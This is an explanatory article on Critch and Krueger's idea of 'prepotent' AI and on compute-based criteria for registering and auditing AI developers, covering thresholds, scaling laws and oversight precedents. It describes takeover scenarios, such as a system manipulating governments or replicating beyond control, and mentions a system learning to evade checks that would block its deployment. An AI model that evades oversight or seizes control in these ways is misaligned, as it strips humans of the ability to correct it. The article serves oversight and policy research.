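# Criteria for identifying AI developers that could build prepotent AI, and the registration and audit duties they could trigger

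## What is prepotent AI, and what are capacity oversight criteria?

Prepotent AI is hypothetical AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of people could then stop or reverse. Computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger gave the word "prepotent" this meaning in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which surveys 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. One direction concerns "capacity oversight criteria", which describe, in numbers or words, what a research group would need to build a prepotent system. A government could use these criteria to decide which groups must register with an authority and allow outside audits of their work.

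### The two conditions

The first condition is that the system's effects are at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The second is that, once the system is in use, no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone agreed to. Redirecting the transformation into another form does not count as stopping it.

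In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch used an example to separate the two conditions. He imagined a robot that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that fossil fuels become unnecessary and relations between states shift. The robot would transform the world, but people could end the transformation by agreeing not to answer the door. Electricity is closer to being unstoppable. Critch thought humanity could probably give it up, but with great difficulty, and he counted this sort of dependence as a major way for an AI technology to become unstoppable. AI could become prepotent this way without resisting anyone.

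Critch and Krueger also define "AI system" broadly, as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or share a maker. An economy of automated companies could therefore be prepotent even if each company alone were easy to shut down. If a system becomes prepotent after its release, they count that moment as a deployment of prepotent AI too, because the loss of control from then on may be much the same.

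### Neighbouring terms

Transformative AI, a term from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, corresponds roughly to the first condition alone. Every prepotent system would be transformative, but the solar-panel robot is transformative without being prepotent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long analysis of how AI might take power from people, uses the broader term compatibly, counting AI progress that disempowered all humans as transformative.

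"Superintelligence" describes a mind's abilities, whereas "prepotent" describes an effect on the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, from science to social skill. Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because a system with only some of the abilities on Bostrom's list might already threaten human survival, and because his arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume something close to a rational agent. A blog commentary on the interview, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, questions whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent is a meaningful idea. Read literally, the definitions allow for one that its owners could always switch off, though it is contested whether they would keep that power for long.

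Misaligned prepotent AI is a narrower category still. "Alignment" usually means that a system behaves well by the values of some person or group, which is hard to define when the group is all of humanity. Critch and Krueger therefore call a prepotent system misaligned if deploying it would create conditions that humanity cannot survive. Critch said in the interview that he would have preferred "unsurvivable", but that they chose "misaligned" because some early readers liked it better. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's digest, points out that this definition treats some very bad outcomes as acceptable because humanity survives them.

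Critch held that nobody should make prepotent AI, though he could imagine an aligned one that builds infrastructure for health and education everywhere and looks after people forever. His reason is what he and Krueger call the human fragility argument. People need a narrow range of conditions (oxygen, liquid water, mild temperatures, digestible food), and machines can work far outside it. A prepotent system would change conditions across the globe, and nobody could correct the changes. Any particular fatal change may be unlikely, but so many are possible that a prepotent system built without effort to make it safe would probably leave the world uninhabitable for people.

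The weak point in this reasoning is the comparison with chance. Critch and Krueger liken an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, but engineers do not pick their designs at random. They accept that care and coordination would lower the danger but decline to estimate by how much. For oversight, a criterion based on prepotence has a wider and more useful reach than one based on misalignment, which would exempt every group that sincerely believed its own system was benign.

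### Three abilities that could make a system prepotent

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably possible in principle, because they see no reason why evolution would have produced the most capable possible controllers of the physical environment. They list several classes of ability that might make an AI system prepotent.

Technological autonomy is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new and independent research. A system with this ability could become dangerous by building prepotent systems, or by expanding its own activities in the physical world until people could no longer contend with it, as animals cannot contend with human industry. Critch gives the example of a small factory that makes more factories, does its own science and mining, and eventually defends itself with weapons.

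Replication speed is an AI's ability to copy itself and consume resources faster than civilisation could react. A virus can similarly destroy a large organism without being generally cleverer than its host, because it only has to overcome one specific obstacle, the immune system. Critch found this route less plausible than technological autonomy, though he did not hold the view strongly.

Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a catastrophe that one man's speech and writing did much to cause. In the interview, Critch described a system that wins public office, brokers agreements between states, and then uses threats and offers to break up every attempt to organise against it.

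This last case doesn't fit the definition neatly. If the system's only power were to keep people from agreeing, humanity could stop it by agreeing, so it would fail the second condition and not be prepotent. It would qualify once governments had handed over so much that agreement came too late. Critch called all three scenarios science fiction. They are meant to show that a system need not be generally superintelligent to be unstoppable. They also make criteria harder to write, because a group working towards automated science may not resemble one whose system excels at persuasion, and a single list of capacities might fit one and overlook the other.

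### Direction 26

The twenty-sixth research direction in the 2020 survey starts from a situation in which one party builds and owns a powerful system and others have a stake in what it does. Those others have few opportunities to examine the system and must respect the owner's privacy when they do. Critch and Krueger propose research to identify which capacities might be necessary, and which sufficient, for any given group to develop prepotent AI. The results could define registration and audit requirements. Registration is a duty to identify oneself, one's models or one's facilities to an authority and to keep the entry current. In an audit, an outside party examines a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria.

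Critch and Krueger try to argue for such duties without taking a side in the usual dispute over regulation. Many people would want outside oversight of AI far weaker than a prepotent system, while others fear that too much oversight would stifle invention. Critch and Krueger argue that both groups could still agree on the extreme case, because the capacity to develop and deploy something that could irreversibly take over the Earth is surely enough to justify oversight. Research that defined this capacity precisely might therefore support limits that governments everywhere would accept.

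The agreement covers only a conditional claim, that if a group can build prepotent AI, outsiders should be monitoring it. People who accept this claim may still disagree about whether any group will ever have that ability. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, without drastic policy interventions. A reader persuaded by that account could endorse Direction 26 in full and expect its criteria to apply to nobody. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen doubts that loss of control is the right thing to look for. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that very advanced AI would give people, along with the easier creation of dangerous technologies. If he is right, a group whose system stayed perfectly obedient could still deserve oversight, and a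 criterion tied to prepotence would trigger that oversight too late.

Critch and Krueger's wider aim is to sort computing activities into four classes:

1. activities that everyone should regard as obviously safe;
2. activities that call for precautions which the developers apply themselves;
3. activities that call for oversight by a third party, because the system under development may be dangerous;
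4. activities that nobody should carry out under any conditions, with the development of a misaligned prepotent system as the example.

They leave the boundaries between the classes to future research, and want that research to also consider systems that could cause catastrophe short of extinction. Later writers have proposed specific numerical thresholds. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, which argues for closing off some AI development, describes a prohibition like that of the fourth class. Under it, the US government would ask companies to halt any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, then set up oversight and licensing. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic on a computer, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

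### Precedents, triggers and errors

Critch and Krueger draw on older forms of regulation. American farms became subject to various environmental rules when they reached set levels of production, land area, service connections or fuel storage, which kept regulatory effort in proportion to the harm a business could do. Critch and Krueger suggest treating large amounts of data, communication bandwidth or processing power in the same way. Their other precedents, from biology, are the US National Institutes of Health guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and related molecules, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's 2016 recommendations on how to evaluate and oversee gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism such as a virus new or stronger properties.

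The farm rules depend on how much of something an operator has, while the biological ones depend on what kind of experiment a scientist proposes. AI criteria could be of either type. In both types, a trigger is the fact that brings a legal duty into force, such as storing fuel, and a threshold is the value at which the duty takes effect, such as a number of gallons. Fuel volume is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly, in this case the damage a spill might do. Training compute can serve as a proxy for how capable a model will be. The analogy with farms has an important weakness, because regulators have seen fuel spills and can check whether big tanks cause worse ones, but nobody has seen a prepotent system.

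A criterion can fail in two ways. It can cover a harmless group, which then bears costs for nothing, or it can miss a capable one. The distinction between necessary and sufficient capacities bears directly on which failure to expect. Let *C* be the set of groups that really could build a prepotent system, *N* the set of groups that have some necessary capacity, and *S* the set of groups that have a combination of resources and skills known to be sufficient. Then

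*S* ⊆ *C* ⊆ *N*.

A law that covers everyone in *N* includes every group capable of building prepotent AI, but also many that could never build it. Electricity, for example, is necessary, but so many groups have it that it is useless as a criterion. Covering only *S* avoids burdening incapable groups but misses any capable group that found a route nobody had thought of. Better research would narrow the gap between *S* and *N*. Even then, each guarantee holds only while the claim that certain capacities are necessary or sufficient remains true, and a new training method can make a capacity unnecessary that everyone had thought essential.

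Failing to oversee a capable group can do more harm than overseeing an incapable one. Suppose that a group has probability *p* of being capable, that oversight of a capable group would avert an expected harm *H*, and that oversight imposes a burden *c*. Overseeing the group is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *c*. If *H* is comparable to human extinction, a very small *p* is enough, and this calculation alone would put almost every computing laboratory under inspection. It is therefore sensible to match the burden to *p*. Registration is a light burden and could extend to many groups about which little is known, with full audits for the few where *p* is higher. Critch and Krueger's four classes are graded in the same way.

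### Judging a group before there is a system

Direction 26 concerns what a group could build, rather than what a finished system can do. An authority can examine a group's machines, money, data and staff before any dangerous system exists. Nobody can examine a system's properties until it exists, and even then its developers may misread them. Critch and Krueger describe how this could happen under the heading "unrecognized prepotence". A team might fail to assess its system properly before release, or release a system that is harmless at first and becomes prepotent later through its interactions with the world. A system's behavior might also hide its abilities, either because developers keep discarding versions that look dangerous, or because the system has learned to get around measures that would block its deployment.

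Capacity criteria give earlier warning but are less precise, because they also cover groups that could build a prepotent system and have no intention of doing so.

Examining groups one at a time would also miss a case that Critch and Krueger describe. They imagine that Group A's online system for developing machine-learning models lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies it, Group A's system finds the algorithm, and the combination is prepotent, though neither group had the capacity alone. In the interview, Critch said he expected most of the likeliest risks to come from this category, where no one in particular is responsible, and that he did not know how to solve them. Criteria for individual groups therefore address the risks he considered more tractable but less likely. For the others, he and Krueger call for assessments of whether publicly available algorithms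 and hardware could combine into something dangerous.

In their June 2020 survey, Critch and Krueger judged that deploying the AI systems of the time posed no existential risk, because those systems were too limited in ability and in scope of use. This judgment did not cover later systems or what the groups behind them might go on to build. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger has since come to consider human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments worldwide change course on AI safety. This is one researcher's forecast, and Mattila, who interviewed him, is sceptical of doomsday scenarios.

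### Can anyone tell what is unstoppable?

The second condition of prepotence, that the system is unstoppable, is hard to measure. The only direct way to demonstrate it would be to deploy the system, try to stop it and fail, and by then the finding would be useless. It is also hard to confirm that a system can be stopped, because the definition refers to what people could do if they all agreed, which they never do. Critch's opinion that humanity could abandon electricity is a reasonable guess, but nobody will ever test it. He and Krueger acknowledge the difficulty and propose to approach it through theory and through small, safe contests in which one learning system comes to dominate another.

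A more radical objection is that prepotence may be unavoidable. Enforcing a treaty that made prepotent AI impossible everywhere and permanently would require reshaping the world's technology and withstanding every group that wanted to overturn the treaty, which seems rather prepotent itself. This objection has force if automated systems enforce the ban beyond human recall, but much less if human institutions enforce it. Humanity could then repeal the treaty by unanimous choice, which is enough under the definition for the arrangement not to be prepotent.

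A related argument holds that systems people *can* stop may be more dangerous, because their owners will find them easier to turn into weapons and will be less afraid of using them rashly. Critch answered such worries by arguing that a society in which many people hold off switches can notice and correct a mistake. That answer supports keeping control, but the misuse of controllable systems remains a separate problem that needs separate rules.

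Despite these difficulties, the concept is still good enough for its use in Direction 26. A farm rule based on fuel storage covers the farms where a spill would matter, without predicting which of them will have one. A farmer who was never going to have a spill faces only some paperwork and perhaps an inspection. Oversight of AI groups can use a rough boundary for the same reason, provided that the duties on doubtful cases stay light. The exception is the fourth class, the groups that the law forbids to continue. They lose far more from a mistaken classification than groups that only have to register, so they can fairly demand better evidence than a rough proxy provides.

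## What would a group need to build a prepotent system?

Nobody has built a prepotent system, so a list of what a group would need has to start from what leading AI developers use now: computing hardware, electricity, money, methods, data, skilled staff and, increasingly, AI models that can do some of the research. A group might not need all of these, because some can substitute for others.

### The candidate capacities

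AI developers use computing hardware to train the final model, to run the experiments that show them how to train it, and to operate finished models that write code or do other research work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate inputs because a shortage of any one could hold up progress. It cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while experiments used the other 90%. A group that could afford one enormous training run and nothing else would probably not know how to use it well.

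A group would most plausibly need a very large amount of computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The top models' training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field made training only about 7.5 times more efficient. These figures describe how developers reached the frontier up to early 2025, and they do not rule out an undiscovered method that needs less compute.

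A group would also need electricity to run the chips. Enough power for a major data centre is scarce, and Cunningham and colleagues list power among the factors that may slow further growth in computing. A group can rent both chips and power from cloud companies instead of owning them. How much of each it needs could also depend on how the system becomes unstoppable. A system that spread by copying itself onto other people's machines might run mostly on hardware its makers never bought.

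Money helps only indirectly, by buying most of the other things a group needs. It is not strictly necessary, because a government could assign chips and scientists to a project without paying market prices, and a thief could obtain a model without paying for its training. It is also not sufficient, because a very rich newcomer would still have to wait for chips and persuade experienced researchers to join. Spending is a better sign of capacity than revenue, because AI companies fund their budgets largely from outside investment.

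Algorithms and unpublished know-how can replace some computing. Mertens and colleagues found that among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less computing than others for the same performance. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile used computing 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. Some of a developer's apparent advantage may come from sources other than know-how, such as better data or a "teacher", an existing model whose outputs help to train a new one. The study counts six operations per parameter for each token (a small unit of text) in training, which leaves out the computing used to build the teacher.

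Some data are probably necessary, though no particular dataset is. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of good data will hold AI back, since improved methods may mainly help models learn more from the data they have. Training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model acts, receives a score and adjusts, can sometimes replace human data. DeepMind's game-playing algorithm AlphaZero starts from random moves and learns only from games against itself, which works because a program can check exactly who has won. No such check exists for gaining a government's trust, so a group pursuing prepotence through persuasion would probably rely more on records of human behaviour or on contact with real people. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data, which leaves an authority little basis for setting a threshold.

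Every frontier model so far has required skilled staff. Good researchers save computing by choosing experiments well. Staff pay is a large expense, at about a third of the cost of training models according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. People could remain a bottleneck if AI can do only parts of research, for instance because it lacks the judgement to pick promising questions. If AI learns to do the rest, the number of employees will become a poor guide to what a group can achieve.

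The newest candidate requirement is access to models that can do research. A group could manage without such models while people can do the same work, and a group that had them would still need hardware to run them and test the ideas they produce. Cunningham and colleagues represent the models' contribution to research as *KC*^γ, where *K* is the computing available to run the models, *C* is the models' capability and γ determines how much computing a gain in capability is worth. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale, and older estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. On those figures, one more point on the index is equivalent to 16 to 35% more computing for running the models, so a group with a better model could do the same research with less hardware.

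The kind of access a group has to a model also matters. If a customer uses a model over the internet, its developer can watch for misuse and close the account, but a group that holds the trained parameters can run and alter the model unobserved. Critch and Krueger recommend closely monitoring, and often restricting, access to hardware that could be used to reverse-engineer the software of nearly prepotent systems.

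### Which duties fit which capacities

A group might be able to build a prepotent system in several ways, each requiring its own minimal set of capacities. A set is minimal if it is enough to build the system but would not be enough with any item removed. A capacity is necessary if it appears in every minimal set. Suppose there were only two such sets, one consisting of chips, a large expert staff and unpublished methods, and the other of chips, a stolen research model and a few people who can operate it. Either set would be sufficient, and chips would be necessary but a large staff would not.

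Every group that could build a prepotent system has the necessary capacities, but many groups that couldn't build one may have any given capacity too, so a necessary capacity suits a light duty such as registration. Suppose 1,000 groups had enough chips and five of them could build a prepotent system. Registering all 1,000 would place little burden on the incapable groups, but auditing them all would expose the private code and records of 995 incapable groups to auditors and use up the time of scarce experts.

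A complete bundle is a much better reason for an audit. If the known bundles identified three of the five capable groups, every audit would go to a group that warranted one. The other two would not be audited but would still be registered, so the authority could watch for them acquiring the capacities they seemed to lack. Each newly discovered route can only shorten the list of necessary capacities and add to the list of sufficient bundles, so legislators should expect to widen both duties over time.

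No one can yet specify a bundle of capacities known to be sufficient for building a prepotent system, so an audit duty today would have to rely on an approximate one. A more exact list could also be dangerous. Critch and Krueger warn that publishing findings about necessary or sufficient capacities could encourage malicious actors to acquire them. This warning applies most strongly to sufficient bundles, which are close to instructions for building such a system.

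### Estimates of the computing required

If computing is the best candidate for a necessary capacity, a regulator will want to know how much of it is necessary. The best-known estimate is in Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra used reference points from biology to estimate how much training compute would produce transformative AI with the methods of 2020. The lowest reference point is the computing that a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP (about 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds). The highest is all the computing that animal nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The ones in between are based on artificial networks of roughly the brain's size, which need more training if they must finish a long task before learning whether they succeeded.

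Cotra weighted these possibilities, added forecasts of spending and technical progress, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the threshold to AI that could take over much of the work of AI research. Her revision illustrates how much an estimate depends on which ability is considered sufficient.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. His median estimate was about three years. One input is the computing required to reach full automation, for which his best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 methods. In the model, AI speeds up research along the way, so the physical computing required falls while developers are still working towards that goal.

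The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, instead starts from the length of software task that AI can complete. Its model extrapolates that length until AI could do all of a leading developer's coding, then simulates how automated coding and research judgement would accelerate further progress. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the task length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The model mainly predicts dates for stages of automation, and a legislator would need many further assumptions to turn them into a compute threshold.

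Cotra's reference points for training compute are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, developers would take 24 to 28 years to get from the bottom of her range to the top. A threshold at the bottom would cover existing models, none of which has proved prepotent, and one at the top would cover no developer for decades. The middle of the range is no more reliable, because it depends on how much weight Cotra gave each comparison with biology, and a different weighting moves it by several orders of magnitude.

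Even the lowest of Cotra's estimates could be too high, because they all assume 2020 methods and better methods lower them. The estimates also concern transformative AI, which need not be unstoppable. They give some reason to watch large computing projects, but the exact level of any legal threshold, including those now in force, needs some other justification.

### Is AI research limited by computing or by ideas?

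A group with modest hardware might still catch up if clever or numerous researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments. This matters more now that AI models help with research, because a developer that improves its software can run more automated researchers on the same chips. If extra researchers are enough, each software improvement could lead to further improvements without any new hardware.

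Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the dispute as an economic model in which algorithms improve at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the computing available for research and *L* is research labour, whether human or artificial. The function *F* combines *K* and *L* into research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers hindering one another, and φ measures whether past discoveries make further ones easier or harder.

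Whether automated research leads to runaway progress depends on how readily labour can replace computing, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the two are complements. With hardware fixed, research effort then approaches a ceiling however many automated researchers there are, and runaway progress requires φ to be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set it off. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing, and runaway progress requires only that φ + λ be greater than 1, which they consider possible.

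Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If companies shift strongly towards computing when it becomes cheap relative to salaries, computing and researchers are good substitutes and σ is high. Using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58. They then allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which makes each realistic experiment more expensive, by measuring research computing as the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

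The second result depends on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They calculate the number of near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so their assumption makes this number the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first result ignores the increasing amount of compute that experiments need. Adding training compute to the calculation changed the result, which should not have happened if the first model were correct.

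Cunningham and colleagues approached the question in September 2026 by asking whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. In their model it can if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

1. how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research effort brings;
2. how much a more capable model adds to research effort;
3. how much capability improves when algorithms become more efficient.

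They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated an actual gain of about 9%. The product of the three is then roughly 0.6, which is still too low, though they think the gain has been rising.

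They stress that this calculation is rough, and different inputs reverse its conclusion. They assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate lowers the required gain to about 7%, which is less than the 9% they observed. The required gain could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less, which raises the required gain.

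AI research can also run short of compute for training or for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes these two possible bottlenecks but leaves both out of its model, which covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI. The strong link between training compute and frontier performance suggests that a group needs a great deal of compute to train a leading model, but it does not show whether better researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

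The dispute over whether experiments or ideas are the limit is unresolved, and the data to settle it are mostly inside the companies. If experiments are the limit, only the few groups with very large computing facilities could build a prepotent system. If ideas are the limit, a group with a strong research model and moderate hardware could become capable quickly. Until the answer is known, it makes sense to require registration above a fairly low computing threshold and to count possession of a strong research model towards requiring an audit.

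### Measuring how computing turns into winning

The dispute concerns how quickly a group can improve its AI. Critch and Krueger also wanted to know when one system becomes able to dominate another, and to find out without building dangerous systems. Direction 26 therefore begins with games, in which researchers would measure how processing speed, memory and parallel computing affect the ability of different kinds of algorithm to beat people or other programs.

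Researchers could next study what happens when one learner is much faster than its opponent. Developers already face a version of this problem in generative adversarial networks, which pair a program that produces fake data with one that tries to detect the fakes. Training can fail if one program gets ahead too early, so developers limit the computing that program receives. Critch and Krueger hope that researchers could combine general results about such contests with mathematical models of human thinking to predict when a system would learn too fast for society to adapt. The final aim is a theory that predicts which of two systems will dominate without having to run the contest.

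*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), published shortly after Critch and Krueger's survey, reports an experiment very close to the first step. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the models varied in size and length of training. Jones saved copies of the models at intervals, played them against each other, and used a program that plays perfectly on these boards as a fixed reference point.

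He measured strength by Elo rating, the system familiar from chess. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Between the level of random play and the level of perfect play, the best models gained about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A lead of 500 points makes the exponent −1.25, and 10^(−1.25) is about 0.056, so the expected score is 1/1.056, or about 95%. Doubling the computing is worth about 150 points, which gives about 70%. Jones rounds this to winning two games in three.

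The results on small boards also predicted those on larger boards, and each extra row and column multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven. Direction 26 calls for this kind of prediction, which lets a researcher estimate the computing needed to master a harder problem without training a model on it. Jones also found that a model with ten times more training could play equally well with about 15 times less computing during the game. Conversely, a group could partly make up for a small training run by using more computing when it runs the model.

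In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) repeated the exercise with the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Ratings again rose steadily with computing power, but less than half as fast as in Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extended the work to Oware and checkers and found similar patterns, though some held only over part of the range.

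The latest successor, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), moved to single-player video games. Zheng and colleagues created artificial matches by giving two trained agents the same levels and awarding each level to the agent with the higher score. In both games, Starpilot and Craftax, ratings rose predictably with compute. They used small experiments to forecast runs with up to 100 times more compute, and the Craftax agent they trained based on these forecasts set a record. The ordinary game score was much harder to forecast than the rating.

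The table converts each measured slope into expected scores with the Elo formula.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold computing | Expected score with twice the computing | Expected score with ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 60% | 78% |

Small differences in slope greatly change how much computing a near-certain victory takes. An expected score of 95% takes about ten times the opponent's computing in Hex and about 210 times in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, but they suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks may be responsible. Researchers can forecast well within a game, but they have no theory that predicts the slope for a new one.

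Jones describes an imaginary contest that may be a useful starting comparison. Each player draws as many random numbers as its computing allows, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's computing wins two times in three, which corresponds to a gain of 400 points for each tenfold increase in computing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language models working on open-ended tasks, uses the same 400 points as the gain from making independent attempts and keeping the best. A system that gains more than this turns extra computing into success more efficiently than repeated guessing would.

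Elo ratings are limited as a way to predict dominance because they assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings are useless. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real games often violate the system's assumptions in other ways, since players change over time and strong players mostly meet strong opponents. Progress may not be smooth either. In Craftax, the best model size fell as computing power rose over part of the range, which Zheng and colleagues connect to a known problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning the rest. They argue that predictable scaling need not exist in every environment.

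### Why humanity is unlike an opponent at a board

A board game has fixed rules, equal starting positions and as many rematches as a researcher wants. A contest between humanity and an AI system would have none of these. Humanity would begin with control of the power stations, the factories and the law, and it could change the rules during play by disconnecting a machine or banning a product. Researchers also could not calculate an Elo rating, which requires a record of wins and losses, because a contest in which humanity permanently lost control could not be repeated.

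A rating also reflects how opponents actually play, including their mistakes, but the test for prepotence assumes that humanity is in full agreement, which is closer to its best possible play. Game results based on ordinary human behaviour could therefore make a system look closer to prepotence than it is.

It is also unclear whether human capabilities will stay fixed. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied when a developer with a constant budget catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and methods, but the second developer's effective compute grows faster. They proved that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of games won against a fixed opponent. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm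 of compute. Playing strength grows much faster than that, so the gap in strength does not close.

An invented example shows both effects. Suppose two groups start out as strong as humanity, humanity never improves, and strength is proportional to effective computing. The large group's effective computing grows tenfold a year and the small group's threefold. After one year, the large group would beat humanity in 91% of contests and the small group in 75%. After five years, both would win more than 99%, although the large group would beat the small one almost every time. Likewise, in chess, an ordinary smartphone can defeat the world champion but would lose to the best chess computers.

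If prepotence means overcoming a fixed level of human resistance, smaller groups with less computing power can still build a prepotent system, but later than the leaders. Oversight that begins with a few giant companies will then have to extend to many more groups. Fogelson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about any danger that arises once a model passes a fixed level of ability. But people may also defend themselves with the best AI systems they still control. Resistance would then rise as the best systems improve, and a group well behind the frontier might never build a prepotent system. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether better AI helps attack or defence more, and game experiments with fixed opponents do not measure that.

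### Relative prepotence

Critch and Krueger see a use for this research well before any system threatens humanity as a whole. One population could become "relatively prepotent" over another if its technology gave it an advantage the other could not resist. Two states might sign a treaty not to develop such technology, and they could use a theory of dominance to work out what resources each side may safely hold. The same theory could then help estimate what an entirely non-human system would need to dominate everyone.

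They also warn that the experiments could create the danger they are meant to measure. A researcher who studies dominance has to produce systems that dominate, and will usually keep the winners for the next round. Repeating this over many kinds of contest could favour systems with a general tendency to gain the upper hand, and that tendency might carry over from games to the outside world. A Hex program poses no such risk because it can only place pieces on a board, but studying one would teach researchers very little about whether a system could overcome a society. Experiments with bargaining, deception or control of real resources would be far more informative, but they are also the most likely to produce a system that dominates people.

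## How well does training compute identify capable groups?

Nobody knows how much computing a prepotent system would take, but a law that uses computing as its trigger still needs a threshold. Most such laws and proposals set one for the training compute of a single model, usually at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. How well these thresholds identify the right groups depends on how accurately anyone can measure training compute and how closely it tracks a developer's capabilities.

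### Calculating training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text and then adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out the adjustment takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

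6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Such a model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ but not one of 10²⁶. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number in use.

Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of full speed, a developer would need about 13,000 A100s for ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations.

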